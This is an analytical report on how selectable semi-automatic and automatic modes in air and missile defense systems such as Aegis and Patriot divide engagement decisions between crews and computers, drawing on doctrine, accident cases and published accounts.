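# Selectable operating modes in air and missile defense systems and what they mean for levels of autonomy

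## What operating modes are and how they relate to levels of autonomy

An operating mode of an air or missile defense system is a selectable setting that determines which steps of an engagement the machine performs and which require human action. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement, up to proposing a target and a launcher, but does not fire until a human authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a human stops it. Many systems in service offer both modes, and a crew can often switch between them in seconds.

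These weapons are widespread. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in 28 air defense systems, cites an estimate that 89 states operate at least one. Well-known examples are Aegis, the combat system of many American and allied warships; Patriot, a ground-based missile system used by the U.S. Army and its allies; Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds of their flight; and Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets. Their modes differ in name and detail. For example, an Aegis ship's crew writes and activates its own stored firing rules, while a Patriot crew chooses between semi-automatic and automatic engagement. In all these systems, the machine can fire sooner if it doesn't have to wait for a person, but waiting gives that person a chance to notice a mistake.

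### One engagement, step by step

A typical system consists of search and tracking radars, a command module for the crew and computers, launchers, and interceptors, which may be missiles or gun rounds. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual divides the work of air and missile defense into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. A new edition has since come out (U.S. Army, 2025). Suppose a battery with this equipment is guarding an airfield, and something appears at the edge of its radar coverage.

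Detection is automatic in every mode. The radar sweeps its sector, and the computer selects echoes that stand out from the background. People influence this step beforehand by placing the radar, assigning its sector and deciding when it may transmit. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one object, with its estimated position, speed and identity. An operator can correct the tracks, for example when two radars have produced separate tracks for one aircraft.

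Classification determines an object's type, such as ballistic missile, cruise missile, helicopter, or decoy. The computer classifies objects largely by their speed and trajectory. Because ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path, the Army's manual recommends basing the rules for engaging them on trajectory. Aircraft are harder because friendly and enemy forces may fly the same type.

Identification determines who a detected object belongs to. The best-known tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because it may be neutral, have a broken transponder or have the wrong code loaded. Even so, the Army counts the lack of a proper code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. The Army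 classes IFF, visual recognition and analysis of an aircraft's emissions as positive identification. When crews lack positive identification, they use procedural identification, which means checking whether the object is keeping to the routes, heights and times agreed for friendly traffic. A computer can apply either test if someone has loaded the right codes and routes, but a human can also consider information the computer lacks, such as a radio call about a damaged aircraft on its way home.

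In both modes, the computer next predicts where and when the threat will arrive, ranks it against the other threats and pairs it with a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator accepts the computer's proposal, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Writers on autonomous weapons describe this difference as having a human "in the loop", who must act before each shot, or "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. Sources apply these terms inconsistently, so the same phrase may well refer to different settings. Bode and Watts place the operator in the loop in what they call "manual" mode, where a human authorizes each launch. Yet on their own five-level scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a system that selects a target and then waits for approval counts as on the loop. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant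 Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) uses "on the loop" for a human who controls only the planning of the automation.

After the crew or the computer fires a Patriot missile, it still needs support from its radar in flight. A Stinger, which is a small heat-seeking missile, homes in on its target by itself. The battery may fire once, check the result and fire again if needed, which the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, or it may fire two missiles almost together in a salvo.

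Whether anyone can abort an engagement depends on how far it has progressed. A "cease fire" order stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which requires the crew to stop missiles in flight too, if technically possible. Patriot and THAAD, the Army's higher-altitude missile defense system, also have an "engage hold" order, which exempts one track from automatic engagement while the system stays in automatic mode. A battery "in automatic" may therefore apply automatic engagement to most tracks but not to the one its crew is worried about.

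### Permission to fire

A mode is a setting of the machine, whereas people give permission to fire through rules of engagement, which are directives on when forces may open fire and within what limits. Within those rules, a commander declares a weapons control status for a given area and time, or for a given type of aircraft. Under *weapons free*, units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order.

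A named commander above the individual crew holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot. A senior headquarters can keep that authority or pass it down to lower levels. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists weapons control status and fire control orders among the tools that commanders may delegate to the tactical level.

None of these definitions determines the operating mode. A battery under weapons tight might run in either mode. In automatic mode, its engagements will comply with its orders only as far as the criteria in its computer match them, and the crew has to make them match before the attack.

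### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In the debate on autonomous weapons, "autonomous" usually describes a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Air defenders use the word differently, to describe a firing unit's relationship to its chain of command. The Army's manual distinguishes three "modes of control". In centralized control, a higher echelon must authorize each engagement. In decentralized control, the higher echelon monitors its units and intervenes only by exception. Autonomous operations begin when a firing unit has lost all communications with higher tactical headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire, under the rules and directives already in force.

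An autonomous fire unit, in this sense, is one whose human commander has more to decide than usual. Its operating mode is a separate matter, so it may be in semi-automatic mode while a battery in perfect contact with its headquarters is in automatic mode.

On March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit, "restricting it to operating in autonomous mode", and that the system consequently misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. According to the same article, the operators had less than a minute to decide and destroyed the aircraft in "perceived self-defence". Here "autonomous" meant that the battery had no link to headquarters. Readers who know the word only from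 arms control could mistake it for a setting that lets the weapon fire by itself.

### How much time a human has

Automatic modes exist because an incoming missile can leave operators very little time to respond. A missile that the radar first detects at 25 km, flying straight at the defended point, arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 m/s (a little under the speed of sound) and in about 36 seconds at 700 m/s (roughly twice the speed of sound). These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular system.

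The crew does not have all of that time. The interceptor must meet the missile some distance out, at what the Army calls the keep-out range, or the missile may still do its damage. The radar and computer need time to build and identify a track, and the interceptor needs time to fly. If *R* is the detection range, *r* the keep-out range, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *d* the time for tracking and identification, the time left for a human decision is

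(*R* − *r*)/*v* − *d* − *r*/*u*.

Take a keep-out range of 5 km, 10 seconds for tracking and identification, and an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 25 km to the defended point | 83 s | 36 s |
| Flight from 25 km to the keep-out range | 67 s | 29 s |
| Tracking and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flight | −5 s | −5 s |
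| Left for a human decision | 52 s | 14 s |

When the missile's speed rises by a factor of 2.3, the time for judgment falls by a factor of nearly 4, because the fixed delays do not shrink. Another 10 km of detection range adds 33 seconds at the lower speed but only 14 seconds at the higher speed.

A crew has even less time to decide if it wants to be able to fire a second shot after a miss. If it takes 5 seconds to assess the first shot before firing the second, the first interception has to happen farther out. This cuts the decision time to about 39 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the crew would have no time to decide, because the first interceptor would have to launch about 3 seconds before the system had finished identifying its target. Firing a salvo instead would restore the 14 seconds but use an extra interceptor.

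This assumes a single missile. In a saturation attack, when more threats arrive at once than human operators can handle one by one, operators must make every decision within the same window. If ten fast missiles arrived together, operators would have about 1.4 seconds for each. The Army also expects enemies to launch more missiles than a defense can engage at all. Automatic mode does not solve this problem because it reduces the demand on operators' attention but does not save ammunition.

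Real conditions can be about as demanding as those in the example. The Patriot crew of March 2003 hit the Tornado at a range of 25 km while monitoring up to 50 tracks. For some short-range weapons, the Army delegates engagement authority to the lowest level, because engagements by its Avenger missile units and its guns against rockets and mortar rounds "cannot wait" for authorization up the chain of command. Cowen and Williams, writing about defense against hypersonic weapons, would keep "management by consent", in which the human must approve, wherever possible, and use "management by exception" only when almost no time remains. They expect that requiring consent will keep operators from trusting the machine too readily, but their paper is a research proposal and does not test the idea.

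### Levels of autonomy

The best-known scale for such arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In its usual form it has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. At higher levels it is less and less obliged to inform the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Semi-automatic mode is at level 5, and automatic mode is at level 6, or at level 7 if the time for a veto is too short to use.

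Bode and Watts argue that levels 5 and 6 can become indistinguishable in practice, because approval at machine speed amounts to a time-limited veto. This slightly overstates the similarity. If a crew fails to act in semi-automatic mode, the system does not shoot down a friendly aircraft, though an enemy missile may get through. Their argument about the quality of the approval is stronger, since fourteen seconds is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether the computer has misidentified a track.

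A single number for autonomy also doesn't show which parts of an engagement are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each can have its own level of automation within one system. In an air defense battery, acquisition is radar search and tracking, analysis covers classification, identification and threat ranking, and implementation is launch and guidance. All three can be highly automated in both semi-automatic and automatic modes. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mainly changes the remaining function, the decision to shoot. An operator who approves a shot in semi-automatic mode may therefore be relying on the system's own tracking, identification and threat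 ranking.

Either scheme can describe a single setting, but it is much less clear how to classify a weapon whose crew can change the setting between raids. An analyst might record the highest level the machine permits, the level its crews normally use, or the level at the moment of a particular shot, and these could all differ for one battery on a single day. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) separates the level of automation from the authority to allocate tasks between human and machine. When a crew can change the mode in seconds, knowing who holds that authority may be more informative than knowing the level. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed level can describe such systems at all, and the answer depends on how the settings work in practice.

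### What the public can know

Technical documents and practitioners' accounts describe what the operating modes do, and written rules state who may use them and when, but these sources don't prove how a tired crew behaves at night. Accident inquiries provide closer evidence of crew behavior, though each covers a single case. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually involve simulated threats and no lives at stake. Comparative surveys cover many weapons in little detail. Human-factors specialists within the military have also studied these systems. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, for example, examined the growing reliance on automation in air and missile defense command. Civil aviation also has relevant experience, particularly with mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do next. The FAA's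 *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the American aviation regulator, calls for an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode.

Much about current settings is classified, including the criteria a track must meet before a system fires on it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) was already restricted to U.S. government agencies, and holders were instructed to destroy it by any method that would prevent disclosure. Working from open sources, Bode and Watts found more about what operators did in the handful of cases where a system had shot down the wrong aircraft than they could generally find for the systems in their catalogue. The public record of how people use these modes therefore leans toward cases where something went wrong.

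## Aegis: doctrine statements written and activated by the ship

*Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, gives an outsider's account of a trained crew using Aegis's settings when nothing was going wrong. Scharre, who had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia. Its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the system and had sailors demonstrate it in a simulator. The names of the settings below come only from this account, but Navy documents also describe the mechanism behind them.

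Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons against air, surface and underwater targets and lets the crew control them from one place. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and by the time of Scharre's book more than eighty of its warships carried it. Its central computer, Command and Decision, controls how the radar and weapons behave. The crew directs this computer with doctrine statements, which are stored rules for handling tracks that meet stated conditions. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text from before 2000, operators use these statements to manage the programs of Command and Decision, the weapons control system and the radar itself. A statement can therefore affect how the radar works as well as when the ship launches a missile. The military specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires writers to explain this function, which lets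 people insert rules to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

The Navy also uses "doctrine" in the more ordinary sense of written guidance for people. A course slide titled *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)* applies "fighting doctrine" to the many publications that together teach a crew how to fight its ship. An Aegis doctrine statement, by contrast, is an instruction to a computer. When an Aegis officer reports "no doctrine active", the officer means that no stored rules are running.

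### One statement and two tracks

An invented statement, with invented numbers, might read in plain words:

*If nobody has identified the track as friendly, and it is flying below 300 m, faster than 250 m/s, on a course that will pass within 2 km of this ship, then engage it automatically once it comes within 30 km.*

Suppose the radar is following two objects, an antiship missile skimming the waves and an airliner climbing away from a coastal airport.

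| Condition | Track 1: missile | Track 2: airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Not identified as friendly | Yes | Yes, nobody has identified it yet |
| Below 300 m | Yes, at 15 m | No, at 2,500 m |
| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes, at 290 m/s | No, at 170 m/s |
| Will pass within 2 km of the ship | Yes | Yes |
| Within 30 km | Yes, at 25 km | Yes, at 25 km |
| Result | The computer fires unless a human stops it | The statement does not apply |

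The airliner fails two conditions, and failing either one is enough to keep the computer from acting under this statement. That does not classify the airliner as harmless, and another statement might still cover the track. The crew can also decide to fire on it, as the crew of the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* did with an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The computer tests the values recorded in a track, and those values may be wrong. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) draws on interviews with current and former naval officers about the campaign that began in October 2023, in which American warships have shot down missiles and drones launched by Houthi forces in Yemen. A former destroyer captain explained that when an enemy drone appears at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet, the radar or the sailors can "swap tracks" between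 the two. If a doctrine statement were applied after such a swap, the computer would test the drone's values as if they were the jet's. The same officer said that ships share identifications over a data link, and that a coordinating ship can force an identity onto a track even if another ship disagrees. If a statement tests identity, a decision made on one ship might change what a computer on another ship does.

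Drones also make good conditions hard to write. The former captain's example of a probable friendly jet was an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying toward the carrier at 340 knots, or about 175 m/s. The invented statement would leave alone both that jet and a drone flying at the same speed. To catch the drone, the crew would have to lower the speed threshold, and then only the altitude condition would protect the jet, which has to come down to land. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that missiles from Yemen were easy to recognize by their origin and speed but that drones "just act like airplanes".

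### The four engagement settings

A doctrine statement must specify an action as well as conditions. Scharre lists four engagement settings for weapons. The first, manual, applies when no statement automates the engagement. A statement can specify any of the other three.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a human must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and carries out the crew's commands | Direct the engagement, including working out the firing solution and giving the command to fire |
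| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Complete the solution and decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile can launch |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the engagement and fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions | Nothing, though a human can intervene to stop it |

A firing solution is the set of calculations that matches a weapon to a moving target. "SM" presumably stands for Standard Missile, the Navy's main ship-launched antiaircraft missile. Scharre does not list the steps that Auto SM automates beyond those in Semi-Auto, so it is unclear how the two settings differ. Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special fires without further human action.

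Semi-Auto and Auto SM would both be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even though the crew does less under Auto SM.

Each of these settings applies to a doctrine statement rather than to the whole ship, and several statements can be active together. In Scharre's example, a ship handles aircraft under Auto SM and cruise missiles, which may give less warning, under Auto-Special. The crew is then in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for cruise missiles at the same time. With four settings and five kinds of threat, a crew could choose among 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, even without varying the speeds, heights and distances in the conditions.

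Doctrine statements can conflict when combined, a problem that a single switch does not have. Suppose a second invented statement puts every unidentified track within 40 km under Auto SM. The missile in the table now meets the conditions of both. Under one, the computer should fire, and under the other it should wait for a human. Some rule must settle which statement prevails, but Scharre does not give it. Galluch did say that crews examine how their statements overlap and test their combined effect.

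### Writing, testing and grouping the statements

Work on a ship's doctrine statements begins months before it deploys. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, considers the ship's expected missions, intelligence about likely enemies and the region where the ship is going. The board then recommends statements to the captain, who alone has the authority to activate them. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific might carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years before.

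When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew first tests the statements with the weapons disabled to find out whether anything in the local environment might cause the system to fire in peacetime. A statement that was harmless in mid-ocean might match aircraft on a busy air route, or a false radar track. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz about "leaders", long false lines on the radar that look like an object moving toward the ship at 780 knots before they vanish. That speed, about 400 m/s, is well above the threshold in the invented statement. If the radar also recorded a low altitude and no identity, such a line could meet every condition.

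Crews can reduce false tracks by adjusting the radar to local conditions, including sand in the air, but the officer warned that sailors who routinely dismiss clutter "could end up dropping a missile". Testing a statement in theater can reveal that it would have fired on that day's traffic, but can't prove that it will catch a future missile or behave the same way after the weather changes.

Crews sort the finished statements into two broad groups: non-saturation doctrine, for situations with enough time to evaluate each potential threat carefully, and saturation doctrine, for saturation attacks. Galluch groups the saturation statements into a package that one button activates, but a crew can also activate statements individually. Activation takes seconds if the statements are already "built and tested".

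The argument for such a package is that few people are available to respond. Galluch put the watch, the team on duty, at ten or twelve sailors. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions, the same people might also be directing fighters, fighting small patrol boats with guns and launching a helicopter, and "you can miss things coming in". He wanted a human in the loop as much as possible, and saw Auto-Special as a setting for a "kill or be killed" situation.

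According to Galluch, a ship has no weapons doctrine active most of the time. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months that way, provided the statements were ready. Such a ship usually operates in manual, its highest available setting is Auto-Special, and switching between the two takes a few seconds. The Gulf deployments he described came before the Red Sea campaign, in which ships have faced sustained attack. The officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz did not say which settings their ships used in the Red Sea.

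People outside the ship also influence how its automation behaves. In *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Fabey reports that the captain of the destroyer *Carney* credited a network of technical specialists with supporting the crew from a distance as it adapted Aegis to the fighting. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that naval forces in the Red Sea used a feedback process 55 times over 15 months to get quick tactical and software updates. These updates may or may not have included doctrine statements. Either way, a captain's doctrine statements run on software that other people write and can change during a deployment, so a crew may need to retest a statement after an update.

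### The Fire Inhibit Switch

A hardware device called the Fire Inhibit Switch lets a crew test Auto-Special safely. When a sailor inserts its key, a red light comes on. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the ship's weapons live. When the light is red or the key is removed, the circuit is dead and none of the weapons can fire because, in Galluch's words, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

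The switch works independently of the doctrine statements. With the key at red, Command and Decision can still run an Auto-Special statement, match it to a track and prepare to engage, but no missile will launch. The crew can fire manually when the key is at green, even if no statement is active. The computer can fire without further human action only when an Auto-Special statement is active and the key is at green.

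This complicates the description of Auto-Special as "on the loop". If a crew activates it but leaves the key at red until a threat appears, a person has to turn the key before the first missile can launch, which looks much like authorization. But turning the key does not select a target, and as long as the light stays green, the computer can fire at every further track that meets its conditions. Turning the key back to red disables all the weapons together, so the crew can't use it to exempt one doubtful track, as they could with Patriot's "engage hold" order.

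Keeping the key at red can leave a ship too little time to defend itself, as Commander Christi Montgomery (2019), a serving naval officer, illustrated with a fictional scenario in *Trust in the Machine*. The destroyer *Nitze* is sailing near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea on a peacetime mission. Its captain has configured Aegis to require an operator's permission, and the Fire Inhibit Switch is off. When the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. The ship launches some interceptors, but too late, and the missiles destroy it.

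A missile flying at three times the speed of sound is roughly 5 km from the ship when it is five seconds away. A doctrine statement that takes "seconds" to activate is no help at that distance, and neither is a key that someone still has to turn. Galluch's practice of keeping tested doctrine ready but inactive therefore works only if the crew sees a fight coming before the first missile appears. Montgomery presents the cautious configuration as standard peacetime procedure and argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment rely on outdated assumptions about how much time there will be for it. Montgomery's scenario is a hypothetical used to make that argument, and it doesn't independently confirm how the switch works because Montgomery cites Scharre for that.

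### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre saw the settings and the switch work together in the school's simulator. Sailors sat at the same terminals they would use at sea, and Galluch played the ship's captain. The Navy did not let Scharre record the exact commands, but it let him describe what happened.

The first shot was manual. The sailors put a simulated track on the screen, and Galluch ordered them to target it. Three of them worked out the firing solution, reporting each step as they completed it. Galluch then had the tactical action officer, who runs the watch, turn the key to green, and gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button. Scharre timed the process at well under a minute.

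The officer turned the key back to red, the crew activated Semi-Auto doctrine, and a new track appeared. This time Command and Decision generated part of the firing solution, which cut the time to fire by more than half. The crew then repeated the exercise under Auto SM, but Scharre does not give the time to fire for that run.

For Auto-Special, the sailors activated the doctrine with the key still at red. A simulated threat appeared, and Galluch ordered the key to green. Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor announced that missiles had launched. Nobody had pressed a button to fire. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre had expected the crew to let the machine work. Seeing the hand on the key, he concluded that the sailors respected the automation but did not trust it.

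In the last run, the computer fired under Auto-Special and Galluch ordered the crew to abort. Someone pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight.

In the earlier worked example, a crew had about 52 seconds to make a decision about the slower missile and about 14 seconds for the faster one. A manual shot takes well under a minute, which could be quick enough for the slower missile. A Semi-Auto shot takes less than half as long as a manual one but might still be too slow for the faster missile, while Auto-Special would leave several seconds to spare. The interceptor in that example flew for 5 seconds before it met its target, so if an abort command took a few seconds to work, the crew would have to send it almost immediately after launch. Human control after launch is more useful against distant targets, for which a crew also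 has less need of Auto-Special.

A demonstration like this shows that a crew can activate Auto-Special and still block it with the key, that the computer fires with no further command once the key is green, and that the crew has an abort command. It is poor evidence of how well crews perform, because the sailors fired once or twice under each setting, at a single track that nobody needed to identify, in a sequence their commander had chosen, and they knew what was coming. The demonstration also left out the situation saturation doctrine is meant for, in which many threats arrive together. The key may be less reassuring with a dozen tracks inbound than with one, because the officer has to decide whether saving one aircraft whose identity is in doubt is worth the risk of shutting off every weapon.

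The officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz described conditions much less like those in the simulator. A combat information center, the room from which a crew fights the ship, has 10 to 20 people on watch. A retired cruiser captain recalled sailors listening to a different radio circuit in each ear. The former destroyer captain said that radars and other systems regularly go down, and that it would be "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through to deployment. This officer added that checking a suspicious track is hard with a couple of aircraft in the sky and very hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. The cruiser *Gettysburg* destroyed one friendly fighter and narrowly missed another in such conditions in December 2024, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Even so, retired officer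 Bradley Martin judged that the ships were "by and large" handling a remarkable number of engagements correctly.

Galluch's account is strong evidence of how one careful captain used doctrine and of what the school teaches. He had 18 years of experience, including service on three Aegis ships, when he took command of the destroyer *Ramage*, and he knew the system far better than any outside researcher. But as head of the school, he is likely to describe practice as it should be, and he cannot vouch for how crews on more than eighty ships behave at the end of a long deployment.

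### A rival list of four modes

The literature on autonomous weapons often gives a different list of Aegis modes, usually attributed to P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009). *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), an article presenting the book, gives the full list but cites no manual, officer or other source for it, so the list cannot be traced further.

| Singer's mode | Singer's description | Nearest setting in Scharre's list |
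|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | Humans work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot | Semi-Auto, perhaps also Auto SM |
| Automatic Special | Humans set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out | Auto-Special, by name |
| Automatic | Human operators receive the data, but the system works without them | Auto-Special, by description |
| Casualty | The system does whatever it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit | None |

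Both lists include some settings that need a human decision and at least one that does not, but they have little else in common. Singer lists no manual setting, and his least autonomous mode is Semi-Automatic, which he says the *Vincennes* was using. Scharre places two settings between full manual control and automatic fire, both with a human in the loop. Most confusingly, Scharre's highest setting is Auto-Special, while Singer ranks Automatic Special second lowest, below two modes with greater autonomy.

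Singer's and Scharre's descriptions of Auto-Special are easier to reconcile than their rankings of it. When a crew writes a doctrine statement and activates it under Auto-Special, humans have set the priorities and the computer carries them out, much as Singer writes. The two accounts conflict over whether any mode is more autonomous than Auto-Special. Singer's Casualty mode suggests a ship that defends itself by its own calculation of what is best, whereas in Scharre's account the computer fires only at tracks that meet conditions the crew has approved.

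Navy documents do not settle which list of modes is correct. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, calls Aegis the first Navy system capable of "a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare", which fits either list, and its overview of the system names no engagement modes. The operator-technician tasks in the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (2025), the job standard for the sailors who operate Aegis, do not name any either. The documents do support the structure that Scharre describes. In the training text, doctrine statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, which implies rules for kinds of target rather than one mode for the ship. Under the job standard, even junior petty officers are expected to configure Aegis to the commanding officer's battle orders, which fits a system that each ship adapts for itself.

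The name "Casualty" may come from the Navy's use of the word, which often means a piece of equipment that has failed. The same job standard includes configuring Aegis "during casualty conditions" and drafting casualty reports, and the training text describes how Aegis automatically switches to backup equipment when it detects a failure. Singer's fourth mode might be a garbled version of a procedure for running a damaged system, rather than a setting that hands the ship's defense to the computer. This is a guess. Aegis has also been upgraded several times since 1983, so an older version may have had modes that Galluch's students never saw.

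Scharre's list is still the better one. It comes from a named officer who taught the system, Scharre watched sailors operate each of the four settings, and it matches what the Navy has published about doctrine statements. An analyst who relies on Singer would place an Aegis ship in Automatic Special two steps below the highest level of autonomy, but in Scharre's account it is at the highest level, and its computer can fire as soon as the key is green and a track meets the conditions.

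## Patriot: semi-automatic and automatic engagement

A Patriot crew mainly chooses between semi-automatic and automatic engagement, a simpler choice than an Aegis crew faces. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is the fullest public account of how that choice has turned out. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, served as an air defense officer in the early 1970s and began working on Patriot before the Army fielded it. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, he led a study of how operators handled the system.

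A Patriot battery's engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter, controls the radar and up to eight launchers. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, one console operator starts and monitors engagements while another makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft. A similar shelter at battalion level coordinates up to six batteries. The battalion's computer can engage targets automatically through a battery only if that battery is also in automatic mode.

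### What the mode changes

Hawley divides an engagement into four steps, and the mode matters at only one of them.

| Step | The system | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: what is it, and whose is it? | Detects and classifies the object | Adds information from outside the system |
| Orient: is it hostile, and a valid target? | Supplies the tracks | Builds a picture of the situation and applies the rules of engagement |
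| Decide, in semi-automatic mode | Waits | Must authorize the shot |
| Decide, in automatic mode | Fires | Can halt the engagement |
| Act | Launches the missile and guides it | Can abort the missile in flight |

According to the 1987 manual, the computer ranks eligible targets in a "to-be-engaged queue", which it re-evaluates every second, and displays two countdowns for each target. The first ends when a launch would first have a good chance of success. The second ends at the last moment when a launch could still intercept the target before it reaches what the battery is defending. In semi-automatic mode, the operator should press the engage button between the end of the first countdown and the end of the second. In automatic mode, the computer launches when the first countdown ends.

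Just before launch, the computer sends a final IFF query. An encrypted military reply cancels the shot and relabels the target a "true friend", and a valid reply in an older, less secure mode puts the engagement on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips the check and fires.

The time the crew has to object in automatic mode is adjustable. The manual lists an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, the minimum time a target must stay on the queue before the computer may fire at it. A dash on the display marks a target held back only by this delay. The same automatic mode can therefore fall at different points on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At 30 seconds, it fits level 6, in which the operator has a limited time to veto. At 0, if a target is already in range when it joins the queue, the computer could fire at it before anyone has read its number, which is closer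 to level 7.

Automatic mode can also save some ammunition. A battalion can set thresholds that stop the computer from firing scarce missiles at less important targets, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator has to remember to hold them back.

### A separate switch for identification

Patriot's 1987 version had a second pair of modes, automatic and manual identification. In automatic identification, the computer scored each track on its location, speed, IFF replies and jamming. A track gained points for friendly signs, such as flying in an agreed safe-passage corridor, and lost points for hostile ones. The computer used the total to label the track a friend, an assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Crews could not change the point values, but they could choose among three sets, for peacetime, increased alert and war. The Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster,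 more reliable and more consistent than manual identification.

The operators also have switches for weapons hold, tight and free, and these determine which labels can lead to automatic fire.

| Weapons control status | Hostile track | Unknown track | Friendly track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Automatic fire | Automatic fire | No fire |
| Tight | Automatic fire | No automatic fire | No fire |
| Hold | Only an operator can engage | No automatic fire | No fire |

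In automatic engagement mode, how much the computer decides depends on the identification mode and the weapons control status. With manual identification, every track starts as unknown. Under weapons tight, the battery would then fire only after a person, at the console or at a higher headquarters, had labeled the track hostile, which comes close to having a human in the loop. Under weapons free, the same two modes would let the computer fire at tracks nobody had examined, because unknown tracks may be engaged. If the crew switches to automatic identification under weapons tight, the computer both labels the track and fires at it.

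### The Safeguard inheritance

Hawley considers semi-automatic mode a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous missile system, and automatic mode a break with it. An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. One remembered conversation with an unnamed engineer is weak evidence for how much of the logic carried over, but the two systems had different tasks either way.

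Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon" at the edge of space. Few non-hostile objects would be at that altitude, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a small loss. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets, helicopters and airliners, where a computer has many more chances to misidentify an aircraft and each mistake may kill a crew.

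Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms too "brittle" for this airspace, meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Suppose a damaged friendly aircraft is flying home with a dead transponder. Under the scoring system, it gets no points for an IFF reply. If the pilot takes the shortest way back, it also gets no points for using the corridor and loses some for crossing a restricted area. The computer counts these as separate signs of hostility, even though the same battle damage explains all of them.

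One example in the manual concerns when to fire rather than the target's identity. The computer predicts whether a target will pass behind terrain before the interceptor arrives, and marks those that will with an "M". In automatic mode, it fires at them anyway. The Army advised operators to use their judgment and wait for a better shot if the target was distant and not yet threatening anything.

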